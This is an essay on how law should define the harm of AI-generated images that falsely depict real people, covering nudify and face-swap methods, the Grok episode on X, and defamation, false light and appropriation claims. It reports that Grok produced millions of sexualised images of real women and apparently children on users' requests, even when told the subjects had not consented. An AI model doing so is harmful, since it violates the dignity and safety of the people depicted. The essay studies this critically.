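# How law should define the harm of AI images that show real people doing things they never did

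## The images and the parts of a legal claim

A synthetic intimate image is an image or video, made or altered with software, that shows a real person nude or in a sexual act in a scene no camera recorded. The same software can also falsely show a real person taking a bribe or throwing a punch. Generative AI, which produces new pictures from patterns in a very large number of existing ones, has made both kinds of image cheap and quick to produce and hard to tell from photographs. The depicted person, meaning the real person viewers take the image to show, need not have done anything for it to be made.

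A person shown in a synthetic nude clearly has a grievance, but it is less clear which grievance the law should recognise. Much of privacy law protects people against the exposure of true facts, and a synthetic nude reveals no such facts because the body is not the depicted person's own. Defamation is the civil wrong of publishing a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, but a picture with "AI-generated" written across it may contain no false statement. Legislatures in the United States and elsewhere have responded with new definitions. These differ considerably, and their wording determines which victims can sue and which makers avoid liability.

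### How the images arise

To nudify a picture is to change it so that it shows intimate body parts the original did not show. Someone with a real photograph can have software keep the face, the background and most of the pose while it paints over the clothes. The software cannot recover what lay under the clothes, so it fills the gap with something typical of the bodies in its training pictures.

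Face-swapping software takes existing footage, often pornography, and replaces the performer's face with someone else's. The result shows parts of two real people, and the performer may not have agreed to this any more than the person whose face was used.

With a text prompt, the user describes a picture in words and the model produces it, so no photograph is needed. Many such systems are diffusion models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains that these models add noise to images during training and learn to reverse the process, so that they can later turn noise into a picture that fits the words. If the training pictures included many of a famous actress, her name in the prompt may be enough to produce her face, but a private person's name usually won't be enough to produce theirs. A prompt with no name should produce a face that belongs to nobody, though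 with billions of people in the world, it may still look like someone.

If a model cannot already draw someone, a user can train it further on pictures of that person. The resulting variant can generate any number of images of her on request, and its maker can share it with strangers. Hawkins and colleagues searched two public repositories and found almost 35,000 variants built to produce identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of about 2,000 variants examined closely, 96% depicted women. Not every variant was for sexual images, but the descriptions and tags on many of them suggested that use. This practice depends on open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what they generate. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's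 service, so the developer can refuse them.

### The Grok episode

Making and publishing a synthetic intimate image used to take several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists them as finding a tool, getting a picture of the target, generating the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. In late December 2025, these steps became one on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI, has a public account there. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the altered picture appeared publicly in the same thread.

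*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), describes how users asked Grok to take clothes off women and children in pictures, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

The most quoted figure is about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool marked 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. In a second process, people checked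 what the software had flagged and found 101 sexualised images of someone clearly under 18. The researchers then scaled both counts up to the full 4.6 million.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, since with 20,000 random draws the 65% should be within one percentage point of the truth. It matters more for the estimate for children, which is based on a count of 101. That count could easily have been a fifth higher or lower, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image matters more than sampling error for both estimates. The Center counted an image as sexualised if it showed a photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. A picture of a nonexistent woman in a swimsuit at the beach would qualify. The researchers did not collect the prompts or the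 source photographs, so they could not tell whether an image began with a real person's picture, whether that picture was already sexualised, or whether the person had agreed. Three million is therefore not a count of synthetic intimate images, and certainly not of unlawful ones.

Writers who repeat the numbers sometimes leave out these limits. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's category is wider than that legal one because it includes a child in a swimsuit, and its figure is an estimate, not a minimum. The images it counts are still sexualised images of children, and X was slow to remove them. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of those in the sample were still accessible on 15 January.

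Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women, which comes to 1.8 million in nine days. AI Forensics analysed over 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire.

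On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and about a week later it said that the account would no longer produce images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Grok's separate app and website did not change, and the images continued on X. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined 50,041 in which it had produced an image. In 1,526 of them, or 3.05%, a user had explicitly asked for an intimate fake and Grok had supplied it. This figure is not comparable with the Center's 65%, because Fontana and colleagues counted explicit requests that Grok met, whereas the Center counted all sexualised pictures, whatever the user had asked for.

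### Torts, crimes and regulators

Suppose a man makes a realistic nude of a colleague from her staff photograph and posts it in the office chat. She can try to sue him for a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek money or a court order, here perhaps an order to delete the picture. She decides whether to bring the case, usually has to find a lawyer, and wins if her account is more likely true than not.

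A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes. A prosecutor decides whether to bring the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction can mean prison, but the woman in the picture is a witness and may receive no money. On 3 February 2026, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, summarised the criminal law that would apply to the man in the office. It is an offence to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, and AI-generated images count. On 6 February it also became an offence to create or request such an image.

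Regulators mostly enforce duties that a statute places on companies in advance. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator opened a case on 12 January over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content on its service. In October it dropped some questions about children's access to pornography for the time being, but kept the case open on illegal content. The fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and would go to the state, not to anyone in the pictures. What a regulator can investigate also depends on how its statute describes the service. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share images with one another, but in February it said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The statute did not generally cover a picture that a chatbot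 makes for one user in private.

One set of images can lead to several legal claims at once. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026 under consumer protection statutes. Private plaintiffs have also brought cases.

### What a definition has to settle

A plaintiff wins by proving every element of the claim, meaning every fact that the law requires for liability. For battery, the tort of unwanted physical contact, the plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally, that contact followed, and that the contact was harmful or offensive. Brushing past a stranger in a crowded station is not battery, even if the stranger can prove intent and contact, because the contact is neither harmful nor offensive. Crimes also have elements, and the prosecutor must prove each one.

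A drafter can make fewer defendants liable by adding an element to the claim, or more liable by removing one. A drafter can also turn an element into a defence, which the defendant has to prove. If there is no written record of consent, a case may depend on whether the person shown must prove that she did not consent or the defendant must prove that she did.

The law has to settle seven questions about synthetic images of real people. The first is what the wrong is, because the answer determines why the others matter. If the wrong is a lie about a person, it matters whether viewers believed the picture. If it is taking someone's face for gain, it matters who gained. If it is the depiction itself, viewers' belief and anyone's gain may both be irrelevant.

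The definition must also say when an image counts as depicting a particular person. A face might be enough, or a caption, or a name in the prompt that no viewer sees. This is hard to judge in practice. When three of the researchers in the Fontana study independently labelled the same 200 conversations, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, and about whether the person in the output was the same as the person in the input. Separately, a statute can cover only images realistic enough to pass for authentic, or it can also cover paintings and cartoons.

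The Grok evidence creates the most difficulty for a drafter in deciding what the image must show. Fontana and colleagues sorted the 1,526 conversations by what the user had asked for, and one conversation could fall into several groups. Requests for more revealing clothes or more exposed skin appeared in 60.4% of them, and requests for a sexualised outfit in 54.1%. Requests to remove clothing or otherwise bare more of the body appeared in 42.2%, and these included a request to unbutton a shirt. A definition that requires visible genitals or a sexual act would miss much of what these users did to people. But a jury would have trouble applying a looser word, just as the three researchers sometimes disagreed over whether an image was intimate.

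Another part of the claim is the act, and a statute might cover making the image, asking for it, keeping it, sharing it or threatening to share it. On Grok's public account, asking, making and publishing were a single act, but in most other settings they are separate, and different people may do them. Consent is also separate for each act, since a woman who agreed to a photograph, and even to its publication, has not agreed to an edit of it. Consent is hard for an outsider to establish. In 57 of the 1,526 conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, which Fontana and colleagues could not check. In the other 1,469, the user wrote about someone else, which suggests but does not prove that the person had not consented.

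The last part is fault, the state of mind that the defendant must have had, such as negligence, recklessness or knowledge. The man in the office knows that his picture is fake and that his colleague never agreed to it. A co-worker who forwards it may believe it is real. The company behind the software may know nothing about this picture but a great deal about what its users tend to ask for. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images of people even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Those users knew there was no consent, but it is harder to decide whether their knowledge is evidence of what the company knew.

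### Seven test images

The hypothetical images below provide a way to compare definitions of the harm. All of them show adults who did not consent in any way.

| Name | What it shows | How it came about and who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The unlabelled nude | A realistic nude of an office worker | A colleague alters her clothed photograph and passes the result round a workplace chat, with no sign that it is fake |
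| The labelled nude | The same picture with "AI-generated" written across it | The same colleague passes it round the same chat |
| The unshared nude | The same picture, without the label | The colleague keeps it, and nobody else ever sees it |
| The bikini edit | A woman in a bikini | A stranger has a chatbot alter a clothed photograph that she had posted publicly, and posts the result underneath |
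| The bribe clip | A realistic video of a town councillor pocketing a bribe that he never took | An opponent posts it without a label |
| The chance likeness | A realistic nude of a woman whom the user supposes to be invented | The user types a description with no name and no photograph, and posts the result, which closely resembles a stranger |
| The satirical drawing | A national politician, naked, in what is obviously a drawing | A critic generates it and posts it publicly |

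The three nudes of the office worker are meant to isolate one fact at a time. The first two differ only in the label, so a theory that treats them differently must depend on whether viewers are deceived. The unlabelled nude and the unshared one differ only in audience. The bribe clip is deceptive but not sexual, and the chance likeness was made without any intention to depict a particular person.

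Two of the seven images should be easy to place. A definition that doesn't make the maker of the unlabelled nude liable fails at its purpose, and one that makes the critic liable for the satirical drawing will be hard to uphold in any country that protects political speech. The bikini edit is probably the hardest to place, because it shows no more of the woman's body than she might show at a beach, yet she may still feel that a stranger has undressed her in public.

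## Treating the image as a false statement about a person

When the office worker's colleague passes round the unlabelled nude, he leads people in the chat to believe something untrue about her. Defamation law already provides a remedy for damaging falsehoods, and it covers the bribe clip as well as the nude, so a legislature might not need to define a new wrong. George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, considers it the best legal route for people shown in sexual deepfakes (realistic AI fakes). *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a Michigan Law Review note, finds that such images will often satisfy every element of the tort. Peng and Lee (2025), however, in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms*, expect courts to hesitate to treat a fabricated picture as a statement of fact, particularly if it carries a disclaimer.

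### The elements that cause little trouble

American courts take much of their law of defamation from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 558 a plaintiff must prove:

- a false and defamatory statement about her;
- publication of it to someone else, without a privilege (a legal excuse, such as the one that covers testimony in court);
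- fault by the publisher, amounting at least to negligence;
- either that the statement is of a kind on which she can sue without proving financial loss, or that she suffered such a loss.

Publication requires only that one other person see the image, and it can happen through carelessness. George gives the examples of someone who looks through a man's phone and someone who glances at a browser tab he left open. A nude that only its maker ever sees does not meet this requirement. George accepts this result because she thinks little if any harm occurs while no one else knows of the picture. A drafter who thinks making the picture is itself wrong will need a different theory.

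Fault is easy to prove against the maker, who knows the scene never happened because he invented it. That knowledge satisfies even actual malice, the standard for public officials and public figures, which requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. As George points out, the defendant's feelings towards the plaintiff are irrelevant, despite the word "malice". A man who says he meant a fake nude as a joke or a compliment has still published something he knew to be false.

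People who pass an image on are harder to hold liable than the person who made it. The office worker is a private person, so a co-worker who forwards the nude is liable if a careful person would have doubted it was real. The councillor, as a public official, would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that someone who found the bribe clip online and shared it knew it was fake or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

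The rule on financial loss depends on an old division between libel, which covers writing and pictures, and slander, which covers speech. Traditionally, a libel plaintiff need not prove financial loss, and many courts still follow that rule. Courts that don't may still presume harm from a few especially damaging accusations, including crime and serious sexual misconduct, so both the councillor and the office worker would probably qualify. The sexual category once covered any "unchastity" in a woman but not in a man, a distinction that some state courts have since rejected. A plaintiff outside these categories has to show a concrete loss, such as a job she would otherwise have got. Under the Restatement, it is enough that the employer turned her down because of what the picture had done to her reputation, even if he didn't believe it himself.

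The office worker must also prove identification, meaning that viewers reasonably take the picture to show her. This is simple when her colleague copied her face from a staff photograph. It is harder to prove that the picture makes a statement about her.

### Whether a picture asserts a fact

Under Section 563 of the Restatement, a publication means what its audience correctly or reasonably takes it to mean, so a defendant cannot escape liability by explaining what he privately meant. Section 565 covers statements of fact, which need not be in words. Section 566 covers opinions only if they imply undisclosed defamatory facts.

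A realistic photograph normally implies that the scene it shows took place in front of a camera. Courts have long been willing to treat that implication as a statement. The Michigan note cites a 2003 New York decision, *Morsette v. "The Final Call"*, in which the defendant had altered a woman's photograph to put her in prison clothes. The court held that the picture implied she was a criminal.

The closest precedent for the unlabelled nude is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Kiesau v. Bantz* (2004). Crystal Kiesau, a deputy sheriff, had let a dog-training school post a photograph of her with her police dog. Tracey Bantz, a fellow deputy, altered it on his home computer so that she appeared to have pulled up her uniform shirt and bared her breasts. For about ten months he showed the altered photograph to people and emailed it, sometimes anonymously, to others, including members of two law enforcement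 departments.

Bantz argued that the picture was a parody, or else an expression of his low opinion of Kiesau. The court defined a parody as something people could not reasonably understand as describing actual facts or events, and it held that the jury instructions had in effect already required Kiesau to prove the picture was not a parody. It rejected the opinion defence because the picture was specific, anyone could check it by asking Kiesau, and Bantz had sent it to colleagues without a disclaimer. The court upheld the jury's awards of $96,000 in compensation and $60,000 in punitive damages.

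The damages in *Kiesau* fit the theory less well than the ruling does. Iowa law presumed that the picture had damaged Kiesau's reputation, so she did not have to show that any officer had believed it. On her defamation claim, the jury awarded her $96,000 for the emotional distress, mental suffering and medical expenses that Bantz had caused, not for lost standing among her colleagues.

The Iowa court took its definition of parody from *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a mock liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine labeled it a parody, not to be taken seriously, in small print at the foot of the page. The jury rejected Falwell's defamation claim because no one could reasonably understand the advertisement "as describing actual facts"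 about him. But it awarded him damages under the emotional distress tort, which covers outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that award. It held that public figures who sue over the distress such a caricature causes them, rather than over harm to their reputation, must still prove a false statement of fact and actual malice. It reasoned that jurors could otherwise punish a political cartoonist because they disliked his views or his taste.

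The U.S. Supreme Court case *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) concerned a newspaper column that implied a school wrestling coach had lied under oath. The newspaper wanted separate constitutional protection for opinion. The Court refused, because someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts showing that Jones lied. The Court kept two limits on defamation claims. On matters of public concern, a statement must be provable as false, at least when the defendant belongs to the media. And a statement must be one that people could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about someone.

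The unlabelled nude and the bribe clip meet both conditions. Whether the office worker undressed for a camera is a question of fact, and so is whether the councillor took the money. The councillor may still have trouble, since it can be difficult to prove that something never happened, and a defendant will cite the video as evidence that it did. The satirical drawing does not meet both conditions, because nobody would conclude from an obvious drawing that the politician posed for it.

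One older decision allowed a claim that involved no factual assertion. Burton, a broker and well-known amateur steeplechase rider, had posed for a Camel cigarette advertisement. In one photograph he carried his saddle in front of him, and a loose white strap looked obscenely like part of his body. Time's *Camel Jockey* describes the "cruel glee of his acquaintances". He sued one of the publishers for $75,000, and the trial judge dismissed the case before the later decision allowed it.

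In the Second Circuit's *Burton v. Crowell Pub. Co.* (1936), Judge Learned Hand agreed that nobody would believe the picture, which was plainly an optical illusion and asserted "nothing whatever about the plaintiff". But it had exposed Burton to overwhelming ridicule, and the obvious mistake only made it funnier. Hand reasoned that a libel need not be false. In his view, truth is a defence because the law values true speech above reputation, and a picture that states nothing cannot be true, so the publisher could not use that defence. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether Burton should win.

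This reasoning would cover the labelled nude, since a picture that everybody knows to be fake can still make a woman an object of ridicule. Hand remarked that Burton's grievance would have been genuine if someone had produced the picture deliberately. But he wrote 28 years before the Supreme Court first applied the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, to defamation. *Falwell* concerns public figures, and *Milkovich* requires provable falsity on matters of public concern, so neither strictly applies to a private person suing over a private matter. However, *Milkovich* also describes protection for speech that nobody could take as factual, without limiting that protection to public figures, and the Iowa court applied the *Falwell* test in Kiesau's case even though it held that she was not a public figure. A plaintiff who relies on *Burton* today therefore depends on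 a narrow gap in First Amendment protection.

### What a label changes

Under the usual view, a clear label defeats the claim. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), which the Michigan note discusses, the plaintiff sued over a doctored picture that showed him making an obscene gesture. The Florida court accepted that the picture alone would have suggested he had posed that way, but it found no false statement of fact because a caption revealed the alteration.

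In England the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reached the same result on facts much closer to a synthetic intimate image. Anne Charleston and Ian Smith played Madge and Harold Bishop in the soap opera *Neighbours*. A pornographic computer game put their faces on the bodies of a couple in sexual poses. The News of the World printed the pictures under a headline asking what Harold was up to with Madge, and explained in the text that the actors were unwitting victims. The actors argued that some readers look only at headlines and pictures and would think less of them (Tan, 1995, *Libel cannot be based on just the headlines*). The Lords held that in libel a publication has a single meaning, the one an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from the whole of it, so the actors could not recover for harm to their reputation among people who had not read the article.

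The Lords did not say that every disclaimer works. A digest of the case, *Charleston and Another v News Group Newspapers Ltd and Another*, quotes Lord Nicholls's warning that those who print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader may not notice a correction further down the article. When the Court of Appeal ruled on the case, The Independent reported a similar warning about disclaimers in less obvious places. A hashtag at the end of a long caption, or a line in the poster's profile saying that all his pictures are fake, should count for less than the words "AI-generated" across the office worker's body, because it is much easier to miss.

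*Charleston* also left open whether an openly fake sexual picture can still convey something false about the person in it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the actors complained that the newspaper had suggested they posed for pornography, which the text denied. They also conceded that the article as a whole was not defamatory, so the Lords did not have to decide the question.

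George argues that a deepfake labelled as fake can still be a false statement about the person it shows. In her view, a word such as "fake" describes how someone made the picture, not what the picture means. Makers of deepfakes strive for realism, and they purport to show how a particular woman's body looks and how she responds to sex. DeepNude, an early nudify app, advertised that it revealed the truth under people's clothes. George also cites research suggesting that most consumers of pornography regard the sex as real even if they know that the performers are acting. She infers that viewers of a labelled deepfake still draw conclusions about the woman in it. After a fake video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread in 2018, strangers wrote to ask her rates for sex. Another woman lost her job after her employer saw a deepfake of her.

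These examples show serious harm, but not that a labelled image is a false statement. The men who wrote to Ayyub may have believed the video. An employer may dismiss someone over a picture he knows is fake, to avoid the attention.

A realistic AI nude might convey three different things about a woman. It might convey that she undressed in front of a camera, but a clear label contradicts this. It might also convey what her body looks like. Viewers who know that the software invents the body will not believe this, although those who think nudify apps reveal what is under clothes might. Even then, a mistaken belief about the shape of her body does not usually make people think less of her, so it would be defamatory only if it made her ridiculous. Finally, the picture might suggest something about her character, for instance that she enjoys what it shows. That could damage her reputation, but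 viewers who know the scene is invented have no reason to infer it, and it would be hard to prove false.

The Court held in *Milkovich* that a speaker cannot cure an accusation by adding a few words such as "in my opinion", because the accusation still stands. But the label "AI-generated" withdraws the claim that the scene took place, so the case supports George less than it may seem to. A vaguer label such as "AI-enhanced" might not withdraw that claim, since it could mean that someone had used software to sharpen a real photograph.

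Some of George's precedents have the same weakness. In *Tharpe v. Lawidjaja* (2014), a federal court in Virginia found crudely altered sexual photographs of a youth football coach defamatory, but the defendant had also called him a "porn star" in words. In a 1934 English case, Princess Youssoupoff won a libel claim over a film in which Rasputin raped a character whom audiences took to be her. Filmgoers could believe that something of the kind had happened, even though they expect historical dramas to embellish. *Burton* supports George better, because nobody in that case believed anything false. Her argument about the labelled nude is strongest as a claim about ridicule, if courts still allow such claims.

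Even if a label protects the person who adds it, the protection may not last. The Michigan note gives the example of a man who texts a deepfake to his friends and tells them it is fake. One of them then posts it without the warning. That friend has made an admitted fake look like a statement of fact, and he is liable because he knew the truth. The maker may be liable too, since the Restatement holds an original publisher responsible for financial losses from a repetition if he could reasonably have expected the repetition. How easily others can remove a label therefore matters, as well as how visible it is.

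### Whether posing nude should count as discrediting

A false statement must also be defamatory. Under section 559, that means it tends to lower the person in the estimation of the community or to deter others from dealing with her. Under a comment to that section, lowering her in the eyes of a "substantial and respectable minority" is enough. To win, the office worker has to argue that such a minority would think less of a woman who had posed nude.

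Critics object that a court should not accept this argument, because posing nude is lawful and contempt for women who do it is a prejudice. A judgment for the plaintiff might seem to confirm that she would have had something to be ashamed of if the image were real. George cites the writer Aasha Shaik, who thinks defamation suits over pornographic deepfakes reinforce the idea that women should not be openly sexual.

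Judges have refused claims on similar grounds before. American courts once let white plaintiffs sue over false reports that they were Black, but generally stopped in the later twentieth century. In *Albright v. Morton* (2004), a federal court refused to presume harm from a false suggestion that a man was gay, because it did not want to legitimise treating gay people as second-class citizens. The fitness instructor Richard Simmons sued the National Enquirer for falsely reporting that he had undergone sex-change surgery, and pointed to widespread discrimination against transgender people as proof that the story would hurt him. In 2017 a Los Angeles court accepted that the prejudice was real but declined to give it legal effect.

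The Michigan note calls this the normative approach, because the court asks what people ought to think. Under a realist approach, the court asks what they do think. The note argues for realism in deepfake cases. Defamation law exists to protect people's actual standing with others, and a fake nude can damage that standing whether or not it should. In a survey cited in the note, by the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace, participants strongly expected a pornographic deepfake to affect a person's job prospects and general reputation. A court can compensate for this damage without approving of the prejudice that causes it, and many judges who took the realist approach said expressly that they did not share that prejudice.

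The note also argues that the normative approach rewards the people who exploit a prejudice most deliberately. It bases its example on Patrick Carey, who posted fake nudes of former Long Island classmates on a website with their names, addresses and phone numbers, and invited strangers to harass them. When he was arrested, he said he had enjoyed how the site's users shamed the girls. If one of the classmates sued, he could reply under the normative approach that nobody ought to think less of a woman for posing nude.

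That is a strong reason to prefer realism once the harm has occurred, since otherwise the plaintiff bears the burden of society's prejudice while the defendant benefits from it. The note is more favorable to a compromise like the one in *Albright*, where the court refused to presume harm but allowed a plaintiff to prove it. This would help a woman who lost a job offer but would do little for one whose colleagues only look at her differently.

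A defamation claim also depends on attitudes that vary by place and change over time. A woman in a conservative religious community has a stronger case than one whose friends see nothing wrong with nude photographs, although both may feel equally violated. The claim weakens if the stigma fades. It would also weaken if people came to assume that any nude they see online is synthetic, because a reasonable viewer would no longer take the image as fact. If a legislature relies on defamation, the remedy may therefore weaken as these images become more common.

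### False light

False light avoids the argument about disgrace, because the plaintiff does not have to show any damage to her reputation. Section 652E of the Restatement makes a person liable for publicity that places someone else before the public in a false light. The false light must be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and the defendant must have known it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A court can find a fabricated image of a woman in a sexual act highly offensive without implying that there is anything wrong with sex.

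The falsehood can even be flattering. Peng and Lee cite *Spahn v. Julian Messner*, in which New York's highest court upheld liability under the state's privacy law for a children's biography that credited the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn with military honours he had not earned. Spahn would have had little basis for a defamation claim over the honours, because they would not have damaged his reputation.

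The Supreme Court set a constitutional limit on false light claims in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967). Escaped convicts had held the Hill family hostage in their home without harming them, and Life magazine later presented a violent play as a re-enactment of their ordeal. The Court held that, on a matter of public interest, plaintiffs like the Hills must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the account was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A widow met that standard in *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing Co.* (1974), where a newspaper had described her expression and mood after her husband died in a bridge collapse, although she had not been at home when the reporter called. The Court left open whether a state could require less of a private plaintiff. That question doesn't affect claims against the maker of a synthetic nude, who knows that it is false, but it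 matters for claims against someone who carelessly forwards the picture, because negligence is enough for defamation but not under section 652E.

False light also requires publicity, which is a stricter requirement than the publication needed for defamation. The plaintiff must usually show that the defendant communicated the matter to the public at large, or to so many people that it was bound to become public knowledge. A post on X would qualify, but a chat among a dozen colleagues probably would not. The jury in *Kiesau* still found for Kiesau on both false light and defamation, even though it was unclear how many people had seen the picture. The Iowa Supreme Court did not review the false light finding, because the defamation verdict already supported the damages.

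The highest courts of Texas, Minnesota, Colorado and Florida have refused to recognise false light. They thought it overlapped heavily with defamation, and they worried that it threatened free speech where it went further. In *Cain v. Hearst Corp.* (1994), the Texas court objected that plaintiffs could use it to avoid the procedural limits on defamation suits. In *Denver Publishing Co. v. Bueno* (2002), the Colorado court added that publishers could not easily predict what a jury would find highly offensive. In *Jews for Jesus v. Rapp* (2008), the Florida court noted that plaintiffs could already sue for defamation over literally true statements that create a false impression.

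The Minnesota decision, *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), bears most directly on intimate images. Two women alleged that a shop employee had circulated a real photograph of them naked in a shower. The court adopted three other privacy torts, including one for publicising true private facts, but rejected false light. Under that ruling, a woman could sue for invasion of privacy if someone spread a real nude image of her, but a fake one would not reveal a private fact, so she would have to rely on defamation. Minnesota's legislature has since given people shown in sexual deepfakes a specific right to sue.

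The objection about overlap is weak for these images. If a court takes the normative approach and holds that a false report of posing nude cannot be defamatory, false light would not duplicate any remedy the plaintiff already had. But false light would not solve the problem of labels, because a clear "AI-generated" label makes people unlikely to take the content as fact, and Peng and Lee find that courts are reluctant to impose liability for false light in such cases.

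### How the test images fare

The table assumes a state that recognises both torts.

| Image | Defamation | False light |
|---|---|---|
| The unlabelled nude | Strong, unless the court refuses to treat posing nude as discrediting | Highly offensive and knowingly false, but a workplace chat may be too small an audience |
| The labelled nude | Weak, unless the court accepts George's argument or follows *Burton* | Weak, for lack of a believable falsehood |
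| The unshared nude | Fails, because nobody else sees it | Fails for the same reason |
| The bikini edit | Weak, because viewers can see that it is an edit | Weak for the same reason, despite the public audience |
| The bribe clip | Strong, if the opponent knew it was fake or recklessly disregarded the question | Available, but adds little |
| The chance likeness | Uncertain, and depends on identification and on how careful the user was | Probably fails, because the user thought that the woman was invented |
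| The satirical drawing | Fails, because nobody takes it as fact | Fails for the same reason |

A claim over the bikini edit is weak partly because the stranger posts it directly under the original photograph, where anyone reading the thread can compare the two and see what he did. The original corrects the false impression, as the article did in *Charleston*. If someone copied the edit elsewhere without the original, viewers might believe that the woman had posed in a bikini, but she would then have to show that this made somebody think less of her. A teacher at a strict religious school might be able to show that, but most people could not. Neither tort addresses her likely objection, that a stranger undressed her in front of an audience that knew he was doing it.

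The Michigan note found that few people had yet brought defamation claims over pornographic deepfakes. It identifies two suits with 2025 decisions, *Doe One v. Nature Conservancy* in federal court in Minnesota and *Heshmati v. Wilen* in California. The Minnesota plaintiffs complained of fake images showing them in sexual activity, and the California plaintiff complained of videos that put her head on other women's naked bodies. The note cites both suits as examples of plaintiffs pursuing the claim, not as rulings that a deepfake is defamatory.

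In a third case, *Pete v. Cooper*, the defendant had liked a deepfake on X and encouraged her followers to watch it. In February 2025, a federal court in Florida treated this as "promoting" the deepfake, a term from a Florida statute on altered sexual images. The statute does not require the plaintiff to show that anyone believed the video was real.

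## Treating the image as an unauthorised use of likeness

The woman in the bikini edit can complain that a stranger used her face without asking, even if nobody believed the picture was real. American courts and legislatures have recognised versions of that complaint since the early 1900s. She doesn't have to prove a false statement or a damaged reputation, so labelling the picture "AI-generated" would not defeat her claim. But she usually has to prove that the stranger gained something from using her face, and in some states the gain must be commercial.

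### Appropriation and the right of publicity

In the late nineteenth century, the portable Kodak camera let amateurs photograph strangers without permission, and newspapers printed some of the photographs. As Goodyear recounts in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded in 1890 with an article arguing for a right to privacy, partly to give people control over their own image. New York's highest court rejected such a right in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902), where a company had put a young woman's portrait on advertisements for flour. The state legislature created a right by statute the next year. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), Georgia's highest court recognised one without a statute, for a man whose photograph an insurer had used in an advertisement.

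The resulting tort is called appropriation. Under section 652C of the Restatement, a person invades someone's privacy if he "appropriates to his own use or benefit the name or likeness of another". Under a comment to the section, the benefit need not be commercial or financial. *Reframing Deepfakes* (Rothman, 2026) sets out California's judge-made version, which requires that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, that he did so for his own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", that she did not consent, and that she suffered an injury as a result. The injury can be to her dignity, because someone else decided how she would appear. Such a privacy claim traditionally belongs to the person alone, so her heirs cannot bring it.

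Celebrities had a different problem, since many were happy to appear in advertisements for a fee. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), two gum companies fought over the use of baseball players' photographs. One had bought exclusive rights from players, but it could not have enforced a purely personal right to privacy against its rival. The Second Circuit held that a player also had a right in the commercial value of his photograph, and that he could grant this right exclusively to a company. The court called it the right of publicity.

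The Supreme Court's only decision on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), concerned a television station that broadcast a human cannonball's entire 15-second act. The Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability, and compared the performer's interest to those behind patents and copyrights. Goodyear argues that courts then increasingly tied the right to economic interests and neglected its original concern with dignity.

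The two claims still overlap. Many courts treat them as one right, according to Rothman, and in Missouri they differ only in that publicity requires a commercial advantage while appropriation covers any advantage. A victim whose picture nobody sold may therefore be able to claim only appropriation.

### The commercial-use requirement

California has a publicity statute, Civil Code section 3344, as well as its judge-made tort. Under the statute, a plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly used her name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without her prior consent, either on or in products or goods, or to advertise or sell something. She can recover at least $750 without proving a loss, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. Rothman explains that the legislature passed the statute in 1971 to help ordinary people sue, because their faces had too little market value to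 make a lawsuit worthwhile.

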